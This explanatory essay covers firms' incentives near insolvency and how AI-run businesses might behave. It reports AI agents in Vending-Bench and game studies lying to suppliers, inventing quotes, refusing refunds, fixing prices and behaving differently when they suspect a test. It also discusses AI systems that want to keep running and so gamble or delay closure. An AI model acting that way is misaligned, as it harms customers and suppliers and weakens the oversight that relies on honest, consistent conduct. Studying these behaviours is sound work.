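A firm that is running out of money has little future business to lose, which puts it in a similar position to a retiring executive or a term-limited mayor. They know their leaving dates in advance, but the firm's end has no fixed date, and its owners can partly choose when it comes. Owners can bring failure closer by taking money out, or delay it by borrowing more or spending less on quality.

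A firm is insolvent when its debts exceed the value of its assets. Even before that point, limited liability, the rule that owners don't have to pay a company's debts themselves, gives them less reason not to cheat. Suppose the firm with V at 95 owes 90 and has no assets except its future business. Lenders have first claim on the profit, so the owners would lose only 5 if every customer left. They would cheat for any gain above 5 that they could take out before the lenders collected, even though the firm's reputation is worth as much as before. The risk of failure also lowers V.

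### Gambling for resurrection

Suppose a firm has assets of 90 and debts of 100. If it closed today, its lenders would get 90 and its owners nothing. It could instead stake everything on a bet that pays 150 with probability 0.2 and 40 otherwise. The bet lowers the firm's expected assets from 90 to 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 40 = 62. But the owners would keep 50 if the bet paid off and would be no worse off if it didn't, so their expected share rises from 0 to 10. Economists call taking such a bet gambling for resurrection.

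| | If the firm closes today | Expected after the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders receive | 90 | 52 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 62 |

The lenders lose 38 so that the owners can gain 10. The lenders would do better to pay the owners 15 to close the firm at once, which would leave the lenders with 75. This bargain is hard to reach if the firm has many lenders, or if the owners can place the bet before anyone knows about it.

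The owners of a barely solvent firm face the same temptation. If its assets were 105, they could close it and keep a safe 5, but the bet would still be worth 10 to them. They would prefer to close only if assets were above 110.

A good reputation can deter owners from gambling while the firm is able to pay its debts, but encourage them to gamble once only a lucky bet would save it. Suppose the owners also expect future profit worth 95 if the firm survives. With assets of 105, playing safe is worth 5 + 95 = 100 to them and the bet is worth only 0.2 × (50 + 95) = 29, so they refuse the bet. With assets of 90 and no way to raise the missing 10, playing safe is worth nothing, while the bet is worth 29, compared with 10 without the future profit.

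### Owners who want the firm to fail

Owners who gamble with their firm want the bet to pay off, but Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, described owners who do better if their firm goes bankrupt. Let N be the firm's true net worth and M the most the owners can pay themselves before anyone stops them. If M is less than N, they run the firm well, because its remaining value belongs to them. If M is more than N, they borrow enough to pay themselves M and let the firm default. Owners may prefer this even when the firm is solvent.

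Suppose a firm is worth $3 million but its accounts allow the owners to take out $5 million. If they do, creditors lose $2 million. Now suppose a building project would cost the firm $20 million in the long run but raise its reported profit enough for the owners to take out $6 million. The owners would choose the project, and creditors would lose $23 million so that the owners could take an extra $1 million. Akerlof and Romer call this looting because the owners, like rioters, destroy far more than they take.

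Because much of the looting they describe was illegal, they subtract the expected cost of prosecution and lawsuits, including the damage to the owners' reputations, from what the owners can take. Owners loot if the remainder is more than N. N is close to zero for a firm near insolvency, so its owners loot even if the remainder is small.

Private lenders would not keep lending on terms that let borrowers loot their firms. Akerlof and Romer think looting is most common where a government guarantees a firm's debts, because the government can keep covering the losses from taxes long after a private lender would have run out of money.

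### The American savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits insured by the American government and lent much of the money to home buyers. When interest rates rose, their old mortgages lost value. By 1980 the industry was insolvent by more than $100 billion, and the insurance fund could not cover the losses. The government loosened the rules instead of closing the insolvent thrifts.

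The US government reduced the net worth that a thrift had to hold from 5 to 3 percent of its assets, and gave new thrifts twenty years to reach that level. It also removed the limits on the interest that thrifts could offer, so they could attract as many insured deposits as they liked. And it allowed one person to own a thrift, which had previously needed at least 400 shareholders, none with more than a tenth of the shares.

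New accounting rules raised M further. Akerlof and Romer give the example of a thrift that takes over a failing one for nothing. The failing thrift has deposits of $3.8 billion and mortgages with a face value of $4 billion but a market value of $3 billion. The buyer records the $800 million shortfall as an asset called goodwill. It can count the $1 billion difference between the mortgages' face value and market value as income over about seven years, but write off the goodwill over forty. This creates $123 million of artificial income a year against a real loss of $80 million, so the owners can pay themselves an extra $43 million a year. Reported profits fall after seven years, but the owners may have left by then.

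Property loans gave looters even more opportunity. A thrift would lend a developer the whole cost of a building, including the developer's own fee and the first few years' interest. The developer paid the interest out of the loan, so the thrift reported a large profit and no default could occur for years. A developer with a good reputation would refuse such a deal, because a default would make it harder to borrow again. Looters therefore looked for developers with no reputation to protect, and Empire Savings and Loan in Texas paid finder's fees for them. Some of the finished buildings were fit only for demolition.

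Looting and gambling both leave a thrift deep in debt, so the two cannot be told apart by the size of its losses. Akerlof and Romer looked at how the thrifts had made their loans. An owner who is gambling still wants to avoid bad loans and wasteful spending, because every dollar lost reduces the winnings. Yet many failed thrifts kept poor records and did not check what borrowers told them, and some did not even ask for an application. FCA, a Californian thrift that grew to $34 billion in assets, reportedly lent to any developer willing to pay 20 percent interest plus fees, a policy known in the industry for attracting projects that were almost certain to default. Such loans probably could not have saved a thrift even with good luck.

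These examples come mainly from legal proceedings, so we learn more from them about illegal looting than about the legal kind. The total cost of looting is uncertain. The thrifts on official lists of suspected fraud cost the government about $54 billion, but that figure may include older losses, and it leaves out looting that nobody investigated.

Benjamin Esty found that 26.8 percent of thrifts with shareholders failed between 1983 and 1988, against 8.1 percent of mutual thrifts, which belonged to their depositors. The scattered owners of a mutual could not easily collect the gains from looting or gambling, and its managers would have risked their jobs for little reward. Akerlof and Romer estimate that the crisis would have cost slightly less than $60 billion in 1993 dollars if every thrift had behaved like a mutual, compared with an actual cost of about $140 billion. The comparison suggests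 that managers looted or gambled less when they had little to gain from serving the owners. But the two kinds of thrift may have differed in other ways, and the comparison does not show how much of the extra cost came from looting and how much from gambling.

### Quality and safety in struggling firms

Good quality costs a firm money now and brings in customers later. If lenders will take most of the income from those customers, or the firm may not survive to earn it, the owners have less reason to pay for quality. *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) showed that debt can therefore make a firm's promise of high quality less credible and reduce the firm's value. The paper also found that debt may make the promise more credible if the firm's assets would sell for a high price in liquidation. This exception would not help an AI-run organization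 that rents its computers and owns little else.

Airlines are a good test of the effect because passengers cannot inspect maintenance and accidents are hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4 percent lower accident rate the following year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

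Rose found a larger and more precise link between profits and accidents when she compared each airline with its own record in other years. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because some airlines have managers who are good at both making money and preventing accidents. The link seemed strongest for smaller airlines, and she found no clear link for the largest. She suggests that regulators may watch large airlines more closely, or that large airlines may have easier access to money. Her data cannot show whether the smaller airlines were short of cash or had less reason to protect their reputations.

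A firm with low profits is also not necessarily close to bankruptcy. Brigham Young University reported that a later study by its researcher Peter Madsen, covering 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Every 10 percent gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. This suggests that the danger may be greatest when a firm is close to its target, and that an airline in serious trouble may become more careful. Madsen doubted that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target.

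The evidence that distress harms quality is stronger for lost luggage and late flights, which passengers can see for themselves. In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, Phillips and Sertsios (2013) accounted for the possibility that poor service causes financial trouble. They found that airlines' quality fell in financial distress but was better in bankruptcy than in distress. One likely reason is that American bankruptcy law lets an airline keep flying while a court holds off its creditors. An airline that expects to emerge with smaller debts once again has a reason to care about future customers. Service may therefore be worst while the firm is still trying to avoid bankruptcy.

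### Firms that become more careful

Company pension funds are an obvious place to look for gambling by owners near insolvency. Many American firms promise their workers fixed pensions, which a federal agency insures. Anantharaman and Lee (2014) point out in *Managerial Risk Taking Incentives and Corporate Pension Policy* that these workers are in much the same position as lenders. A failing firm could invest the pension fund in shares, use any gains to reduce its own contributions, and leave any losses to the workers and the insurer.

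Rauh (2009), in *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management*, found that financially weaker firms took less risk with their pension investments. Firms with weak credit ratings and poorly funded pension plans held more government debt and cash in those plans, while stronger firms held more shares. The same pattern appeared within individual firms over time, so it was not just a result of cautious firms happening to be weak. Rauh concluded that the wish to avoid costly financial distress explained firms' choices better than any wish to pass risk to others.

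*Risk shifting in pension investment* disputes this result. It found signs of gambling when a firm was in distress and its pension plan was also severely underfunded. The effect was milder in Britain, where riskier plans pay higher insurance premiums. This finding and the earlier one could both be right if most weak firms still hope to recover and only those with almost nothing left to lose start to gamble.

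Erik Gilje found in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016) that oil and gas companies also became more cautious as they approached distress. They shifted away from drilling in unexplored areas, which is riskier than drilling near known deposits. These companies pick their own wells and could easily have gambled, so the result seriously challenges the simple theory that firms take more risk near insolvency.

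Lenders' powers help explain this caution. A covenant is a condition in a loan contract, such as a minimum ratio of assets to debts. If the borrower breaks it, the lender can demand repayment or insist on new terms. In the gambling example, the owners want the bet once assets fall below 110, so a covenant that let lenders step in at 120 could stop them in time. Lenders can also make short-term loans, which the firm must keep asking to renew, or take collateral, which is property they can seize after a default.

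Managers often have different interests from owners, too. An owner with shares in many companies can afford for one to fail, but that company's manager may lose a salary and the chance of another job. According to Akerlof and Romer, managers at thrifts with many small shareholders wanted to keep their jobs and reputations, and passed up looting that would have made the owners much richer.

### Which brakes would hold an AI-run firm

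Nobody has yet studied an AI-run firm as it became insolvent. Research on human-run firms doesn't separate the effect of managers' fear for their careers from the effects of fear of prison or dislike of fraud, so we can't use it to estimate how much restraint would remain in a manager with no career to protect.

Covenants would still give lenders power over a firm whose manager had no career to protect, but only if lenders learn of trouble before the money is gone. An AI-run firm could move its money in seconds, while lenders often rely on quarterly accounts. Lenders could ask for continuous access to the accounts and a right to approve large payments, though there is no evidence yet on whether this would be fast enough. Collateral would help less with a firm that rents most of what it uses.

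At many thrifts, a conflict of interest between managers and owners protected creditors. An AI system that faithfully served its owners would not have that conflict. It might refuse to commit fraud, but that would not rule out the goodwill scheme, which was within the accounting rules. Creditors would need a system that also gave weight to their interests, or owners who had to pay some of the losses.

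A system that mainly wanted to keep running would have no use for dividends, so it would have less reason to loot the firm, unless it could take the firm's money and start again as a new company. It might still gamble for resurrection, because a 20 percent chance of survival is better than none. It would also want to delay closure as long as possible, even if that meant taking payment for work it would probably never deliver.

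Courts could still punish human owners who ordered or allowed looting, although proving what they knew might be difficult. Investigators of the thrifts recognized looting partly because paperwork was missing. An AI system could easily produce a complete and plausible file for every worthless loan. Investigators would then have to show that the loans could never have been repaid, which takes much more work than noticing a missing application.

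## How AI agents behave in repeated games and simulated businesses

Researchers have had AI agents play many of the repeated games that students played in the laboratory. The agents were language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Some models have also run a vending machine for a simulated year. This is closer to real business than a ten-round game, but a bad reputation probably does a model no harm there.

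### Ten rounds with a known end

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other nothing. The instructions stated that there would be ten rounds, and each player could see all earlier moves.

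The table shows how often three of the models cooperated, as a percentage of their choices. It covers all the cooperation games, some of which asked players to contribute to a common fund.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 99 to 100 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 86.9 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
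| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | under 2.7 | under 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than 54 percent of the time in round nine, but never in round ten. Against an opponent that plays tit for tat, the most profitable plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. Cooperating throughout or defecting from round nine earns 30. Affonso compares Gemini's pattern to the model by Kreps and his colleagues, in which a calculating player builds up trust and exploits it near the end.

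GPT-5 Nano defected from the start, as backward induction predicts, but it may not have reasoned that way. Affonso interprets its behavior as treating each round as a separate game, in which defection always earns more. A player who does this will defect whether or not it knows when the rounds will end. It also does badly against tit for tat, earning only 14 points.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the hardest model to interpret. It cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds, while people usually cooperate in only 10 to 20 percent. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may just not apply backward induction to such choices.

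The drop from nearly 100 to 57 percent may have little to do with the approaching end. Opus 4.6 played against fixed strategies, including one that always defects, and it rarely cooperated with an opponent that had just defected. If about 59 percent of its opponents cooperated in round nine, its usual habits would produce

0.59 × 92.8 + 0.41 × 4.5 ≈ 57 percent

in round ten. So it may have gone on treating each opponent as that opponent had treated it, without paying any attention to the end.

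This difference would matter to a customer in the seller's game described earlier, who buys if honesty is at least as likely as cheating. A seller that was honest in 57 percent of final rounds would narrowly meet that standard, so customers would buy even in the last round and backward induction could not start. But if customers knew that a seller would act like Gemini 3 Pro, they would refuse the last sale, and trade in earlier rounds could then unravel.

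The exact percentages are uncertain. Affonso ran only one trial of each pairing for the nine most advanced models. The model with the fewest cooperation games had 56, so the margin of error on 57 percent would be about 13 points either way. The paper also reports a total of 51,906 trials, but its two sets add up to nearly 58,000. Neither problem could easily explain a gap between 57 percent and zero.

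Results for one model are also a poor guide to how the next will behave. The cooperation rate fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent over four generations. Size explains part of OpenAI's decline, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. A company that upgraded its model could therefore change how it treated its partners without intending to.

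### Familiar partners and strangers

An organization usually deals with many customers, most of whom know it only through its record. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this situation with repeated dealings between the same two partners. They tested six models in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player earns nothing.

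Every model defected when the game lasted a single round. In the repeated version, whether the game continued after each round was random. If a player's partner responds to one defection by defecting in every later round, the player does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting when the probability of another round is at least 1/2.

The same threshold applies when players meet a new partner each round, as long as every new partner sees their record and punishes past defection. In practice, however, Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation deteriorated drastically when partners changed. This seriously weakens the view that reputation is enough to sustain cooperation, because an organization's reputation matters most with people who have never dealt with it.

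One possible reason is that records can be ambiguous. A player that defected in its last game may have been cheating, or may have been punishing a cheat. To tell which, a new partner has to know what the other player in that game had done before, and perhaps what that player's own partners had done.

The models cooperated most when they could sign contracts or delegate their decisions to a mediator, a third party whose rules everyone knows in advance. For example, a contract could require a lone defector to pay the other player 2. The defector would then keep only 1, less than the 2 from cooperating, and the victim would receive 2 instead of nothing. In this game, any payment above 1 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. The payment works like a bond, and the result supports the view that agents need something to lose if they are to behave well.

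Tewolde and colleagues also ran a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. Cooperation increased under these arrangements. In markets with enforceable contracts, competition might therefore favor cooperative AI-run organizations, although the simulation assumed that the contracts would be honored.

The models mostly explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs. This may be one reason they all defected in single-round games, while Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in Affonso's final rounds. However, players in those final rounds had also had nine earlier rounds to build goodwill.

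### A year in charge of a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could keep doing a simple job over a long period by having them run a simulated vending machine. The main problem at the time was incompetence. Some models usually made a profit, but every model had runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in an irrelevant train of thought.

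*Vending-Bench 2* is Andon Labs' harder version of its original Vending-Bench test. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the vending machine's location. Some suppliers overcharge or promise one thing and deliver another, and others go out of business. Customers can demand refunds at any time.

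The instructions state that the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. Unrealized profits don't count, so neither stock left in the machine nor the goodwill of customers who might have come back adds to the score. Every model therefore faces a last-period problem with a known end date.

Claude Opus 5 earned about $10,700 over the year, or $29 a day. Suppose customers remembered how it treated them, and refusing a $10 refund reduced all later profit by 1 percent, or 29 cents a day. The refusal would cost $77 with 265 days left but less than $10 with 34 days left, so a profit-seeking model would pay refunds for eleven months and refuse them in the last.

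Refusing refunds probably does not reduce later sales in the test. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the factors that determine sales, but not the machine's treatment of earlier customers, though the list may be incomplete. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product has a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity (how strongly sales react to price). None of these would change after a refused refund.

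If sales don't depend on past conduct, refusing a refund is as profitable on the first day as on the last, so the restraint condition fails all year. The test would then show how models treat customers when the models have no reputation to lose, but not whether a reputation would restrain them.

### Honest and dishonest models

Several later Claude models behaved much as Claude Opus 4.6 did in February 2026. According to the blog Claude World, the model's end-of-year review listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars. The model also told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, but it had bought from competitors and went on to place only one more order. The supplier cut its price by 40 percent in response to the claim, which suggests that lying to suppliers was worth more than refusing refunds.

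Andon Labs compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 in a simulated vending machine business, where each model received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none and GPT-5.5 paid them all. GPT-5.5 still made more money in the Arena version of the test, where several models run machines at the same location, but it earned less than Opus 4.7 when each ran a machine alone.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers newer models. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, so ordinary mistakes don't count as dishonesty. The table lists models by their average final balance when they ran a machine alone.

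| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods that it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, ignored refund requests, joined or proposed price cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
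| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, organized a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices, paid all refunds |

The highest and lowest balances in this table both belong to models that dealt honestly with suppliers. Honesty doesn't prevent a model from winning, but the comparison can't show how much money it costs, because GPT-6 Astra might have earned still more by inventing quotes. A better test would run the same model with and without an instruction to be honest.

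A model can also become more honest and less profitable without one change causing the other. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models, and much lower earnings. But Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and often left its vending machine mostly empty. It did better when Andon Labs let it reason less, perhaps because it then ran out of memory less often.

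### Misconduct early and late in the year

If fear for their reputation were restraining these models, they should behave worse toward the end of the year. Andon Labs has published dated examples of lies, but no daily count that would show whether this happens. The lies begin very early. On day 6, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. The model then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

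On day 200 of another run, the same model told a new supplier that its old one had for months charged prices about 21% lower than those it had actually paid. It had dealt with the old supplier for about three weeks. On day 303, Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another charged $2.45 when the real price was $2.55.

A last-period problem can't explain a lie on day 6, with almost the whole year left. The simplest explanation is that lying was profitable from the start. The supplier could have checked the price or warned others, but it matched the price instead. The examples can't rule out an increase in lying near the end, because Andon Labs chose them as illustrations. The models did prepare for the end in other ways. For example, Opus 4.8 kept notes under names such as "endgame_plan".

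Andon Labs could test whether reputation matters by making sales fall after each refused refund, and by telling some models the final date while ending other runs at random, as Dal Bó did with students. If all the models paid refunds at first and only those that knew the date stopped in the last month, reputation would be the likely reason they had paid. If models refused refunds from the first day despite losing sales, they would be either badly mistaken or very impatient.

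### Truces and cartels between rivals

Rivals in the Arena can remember what a model has done and retaliate. The models can email one another, trade goods and send money. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the models in the July 2026 games knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human names hid which model ran each machine.

A truce between rivals works much like cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each machine earns $30 a day during the truce and $10 a day in a price war, and a model that undercuts its rivals earns $60 that day. Breaking the truce gains $30 once and loses $20 on every later day. Keeping the truce therefore earns more if at least two days remain after the day of the undercut, so a model that breaks it in midyear has either predicted that its rivals would cooperate again or miscalculated.

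TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke truces and invented supplier quotes. It finished the July games with about $7,000, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. The $400 gap could easily be luck, though breaking truces may have kept Opus 5 out of first place.

The models also used threats to enforce agreements. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with rivals to raise the price of its main drinks by about 34 percent. When a competitor charged less, Opus 4.8 warned that a price war would bankrupt that competitor first. In the folk theorem, this kind of punishment makes cooperation possible. In one run, Opus 4.8 recorded that the agreement had held perfectly.

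Customers paid higher prices because of this cooperation. An AI-run organization that values future dealings may keep its word even when it has promised its rivals to overcharge the public. Protecting its reputation with rivals can therefore damage its reputation with customers, and in the Arena the rivals were better able to punish it. Customers there nearly always buy from the cheapest machine, but this doesn't protect them once the agents running the machines have all agreed on a price.

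Willingness to collude has not risen with every new model. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Claude Opus 5.5, released two months later, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, so its refusal to fix prices did not reflect a general commitment to honesty.

### Restraint from fear of consequences

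When Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest plan, its reason usually seemed to be the possible consequences. In one case it rejected a proposal for joint price increases as risky and probably against the rules. In another it noticed that rivals could report unfair behavior, decided that the rules did not forbid price coordination, and went ahead with it. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had explained its refusals by saying that ethics mattered more than short-term gains.

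Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier and proposed price fixing but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. In one run it called price fixing unethical and illegal, but later considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". Andon Labs speculates that the model may have been avoiding the most easily detected misconduct rather than the most harmful.

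If this is correct, the chance of exposure, q, affects AI agents much as the restraint condition assumes, and better records and inspections would improve their behavior. But a model restrained by the chance of exposure would be a poor choice for work that nobody can check, and its good conduct under supervision would not predict how it behaved unsupervised.

The evidence for differences between models is weak. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose a cartel. However, it also proposed coordination in a larger share of its emails.

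Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price fixing in its five Arena games against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and it finished behind both. GPT-5.5 accepted none of Fable 5's proposals, which limited what a cartel could achieve. However, Andon Labs had found GPT-5.5 taking part in price cartels in an earlier comparison, so its refusals may depend on the situation.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may treat dishonesty as harmless if it recognizes that the vending machine is simulated. Fable 5 gave this as a reason for not paying its customers. A person who lies in a board game may still be honest at work, and the test doesn't show whether the model would treat real customers the same way.

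A model that suspects it is being tested can also become more careful. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered what punishments the designers might have built into the simulation. 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question. It ordered in small quantities, missed wholesale prices and finished twelfth. Its suspicion was partly justified, since the published description of the test mentions dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds.

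The instructions, which make money the only thing that counts and do not mention customers' interests, may matter as much as the suspicion. Some of the dishonesty may therefore come from obeying an order to maximize profit, which a company could change. But real owners also want profit, and a model that becomes dishonest whenever its owner stresses profit would still be dangerous to the people who deal with it. Affonso planned to test how different stories and goals affected cooperation but did not do so on a large scale.

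The models in these tests could lose only points in a game or dollars in a simulated account, which aren't comparable to a real firm's future. Good behavior in a ten-round game is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse a large and permanent gain. We also can't conclude that a model would take such a gain because it behaved badly over the price of a soda.

### Machines with real customers

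According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had installed seven real vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses. The agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and people restocked the machines for a fee. Customers sent requests through the office messaging system. Because they worked in the same building, they could easily warn one another about an agent that cheated them. A bad reputation could therefore reduce the agent's sales, which apparently cannot happen in the simulation.

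A trial at the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 failed too badly to test whether the prospect of losing future profit restrains an AI agent. One Claude agent ran a large kiosk in the newspaper's offices and another acted as chief executive, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. They started with $1,000. The kiosk agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business soon failed. An agent must be able to earn a steady profit before the prospect of losing it can restrain the agent. Several newer models have reached that level in simulation, so repeating the office trial with one of them and announcing a closing date in advance would be a much better test.

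## Whether AI-run organizations would be more patient than human-run ones

The prospect of future profit restrains an organization only if whoever runs it cares about that profit and expects it to arrive. AI systems don't grow old or retire, so they could in principle look much further ahead than human managers. But developers now replace many AI models after little more than a year, which could make AI systems less patient than human managers.

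### Four meanings of patience

An AI-run organization can be patient in one sense and impatient in another. One sense is whether the system's own goals give less weight to later results. A system whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible, no matter when, has a discount rate of zero.

Training and instructions can impose a time horizon, as Vending-Bench 2 does by counting only the final bank balance. An organization that is less likely to survive also has less reason to value future gains, even if nobody in it is impatient. The owners may want money soon, and they can order the system to raise this quarter's profit or replace it with one that will.

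The risk of death and impatience are easy to confuse because both lower the discount factor δ. *Why wait?* (2026), a study of decisions about time in biology, economics and machine learning, reports that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those of humans and animals. Most human impatience must therefore have other causes, and a decision-maker that could not die would not automatically be patient.

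An owner's patience can also differ from its agent's. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between buyers and suppliers, distinguishes the discount factor an agent's prompt sets for each round of offers from how its owner discounts real time. Agents finish a round in seconds, while the business may have to wait for human approval. An owner in a hurry could therefore instruct its agent to bargain patiently.

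### How patient human-run companies are

*A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies’ Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (Poterba and Summers, 1995) reports on a 1990 survey sent to the chief executives of the Fortune 1,000, a list of large American companies. Respondents' hurdle rate, the minimum return they required from new projects, averaged 12.2 percent a year after inflation. Shares had historically returned about 7 percent and corporate bonds less than 2. If the firm with V at 95 discounted its profit at 12.2 percent instead of 5, V would fall to 55.

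Fewer than a quarter of the executives replied, and those worried about short-sightedness may have been the most willing to answer. A high hurdle rate is also an imperfect sign of impatience. Poterba and Summers note that some managers raise the rate because their staff submit overly optimistic forecasts. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan, in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, connect high rates with the value of being able to delay an investment. A company that can build a factory now or next year may require an unusually high return before committing, because next year it will know more about demand.

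Habit also seems to affect how patient companies are. Gormsen and Huber (2023), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, found that companies take many years to adjust their discount rates when their cost of capital changes. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, an NBER summary of that research, reports that a 1-percentage-point change in the cost of capital moves the discount rate by only 0.25 points. An AI system could update its discount rate every day, which would make it more patient than human managers after interest rates fell and less patient after they rose.

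Other evidence points to pressure from investors. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) found that most of the financial executives they surveyed would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) found that companies listed on the stock market invested less than similar private companies and responded less to new opportunities. In a survey for a consultancy and a pension fund, Bailey, Bérubé and colleagues (2014) found that 79 percent of executives and directors felt the most pressure to produce results within two years.

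Managers may also neglect the distant future because they cannot predict it. Graham (2022), in *Presidential Address*, found that companies base decisions on internal forecasts they consider reliable only two years ahead. Better forecasting by AI systems could lengthen that horizon even if nobody valued later profit more than they do now.

Companies aren't always short-sighted, however. In the survey by Poterba and Summers, 81 percent of executives said they had never passed up a profitable investment for fear of the stock market's reaction. On average, about a fifth of research budgets went to projects with no expected payoff within five years.

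*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within ten years of first reporting sales in the database. Old companies were about as likely to disappear in a given year as young ones, which supports the restraint condition's assumption of a constant chance of survival.

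A half-life of ten years implies a yearly survival chance of about 93 percent. With a profit of 10 a year, V is 80 at an interest rate of 5 percent and 49 at a hurdle rate of 12.2 percent. But only 8 percent of the disappearances were bankruptcies or liquidations, while 45 percent were mergers and acquisitions, where the buyer may pay for the company's reputation. If only bankruptcies and liquidations ended future profit, V at 5 percent would be about 179.

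A typical listed company has between five and eighteen years' profit at stake, depending mainly on how heavily its managers discount future profit and what happens to the company's value when it disappears. An AI-run organization would need to have more than that at stake to count as more patient.

### The case for more patience

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Such a system would not age, and copies in many places would protect it against accidents and assassination. Error-correcting codes, which detect and repair damage to digital data, could preserve its goals almost perfectly.

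Experience might still change those goals, so before an important decision the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask what it would do. It could also consult several copies with different experience and follow the majority. If each of five copies had an independent 10 percent chance that its goals had drifted, the chance that most of them had drifted would be less than 1 percent. Majority voting works much less well if the same experience misleads all the copies.

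Finnveden and colleagues claim that it is feasible for an institution to last for millions of years, but they leave open how likely this is. Their argument depends on developers learning to give AI systems the goals they intend. It also concerns an institution that no rival can destroy, whereas an ordinary company can lose its customers to a competitor next year.

Removing old age may change less than one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging. Companies already outlive their managers, and Daepp and colleagues found no sign that older companies are much more likely to disappear.

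Goals can also be stable without being patient. A system built to maximize the current quarter's sales would keep doing so for as long as its copies lasted. An AI system's more realistic advantage over a human executive is that it doesn't need a retirement date or shares that vest. If its goal is the company's long-run profit, no personal deadline interferes.

### How soon developers replace their models

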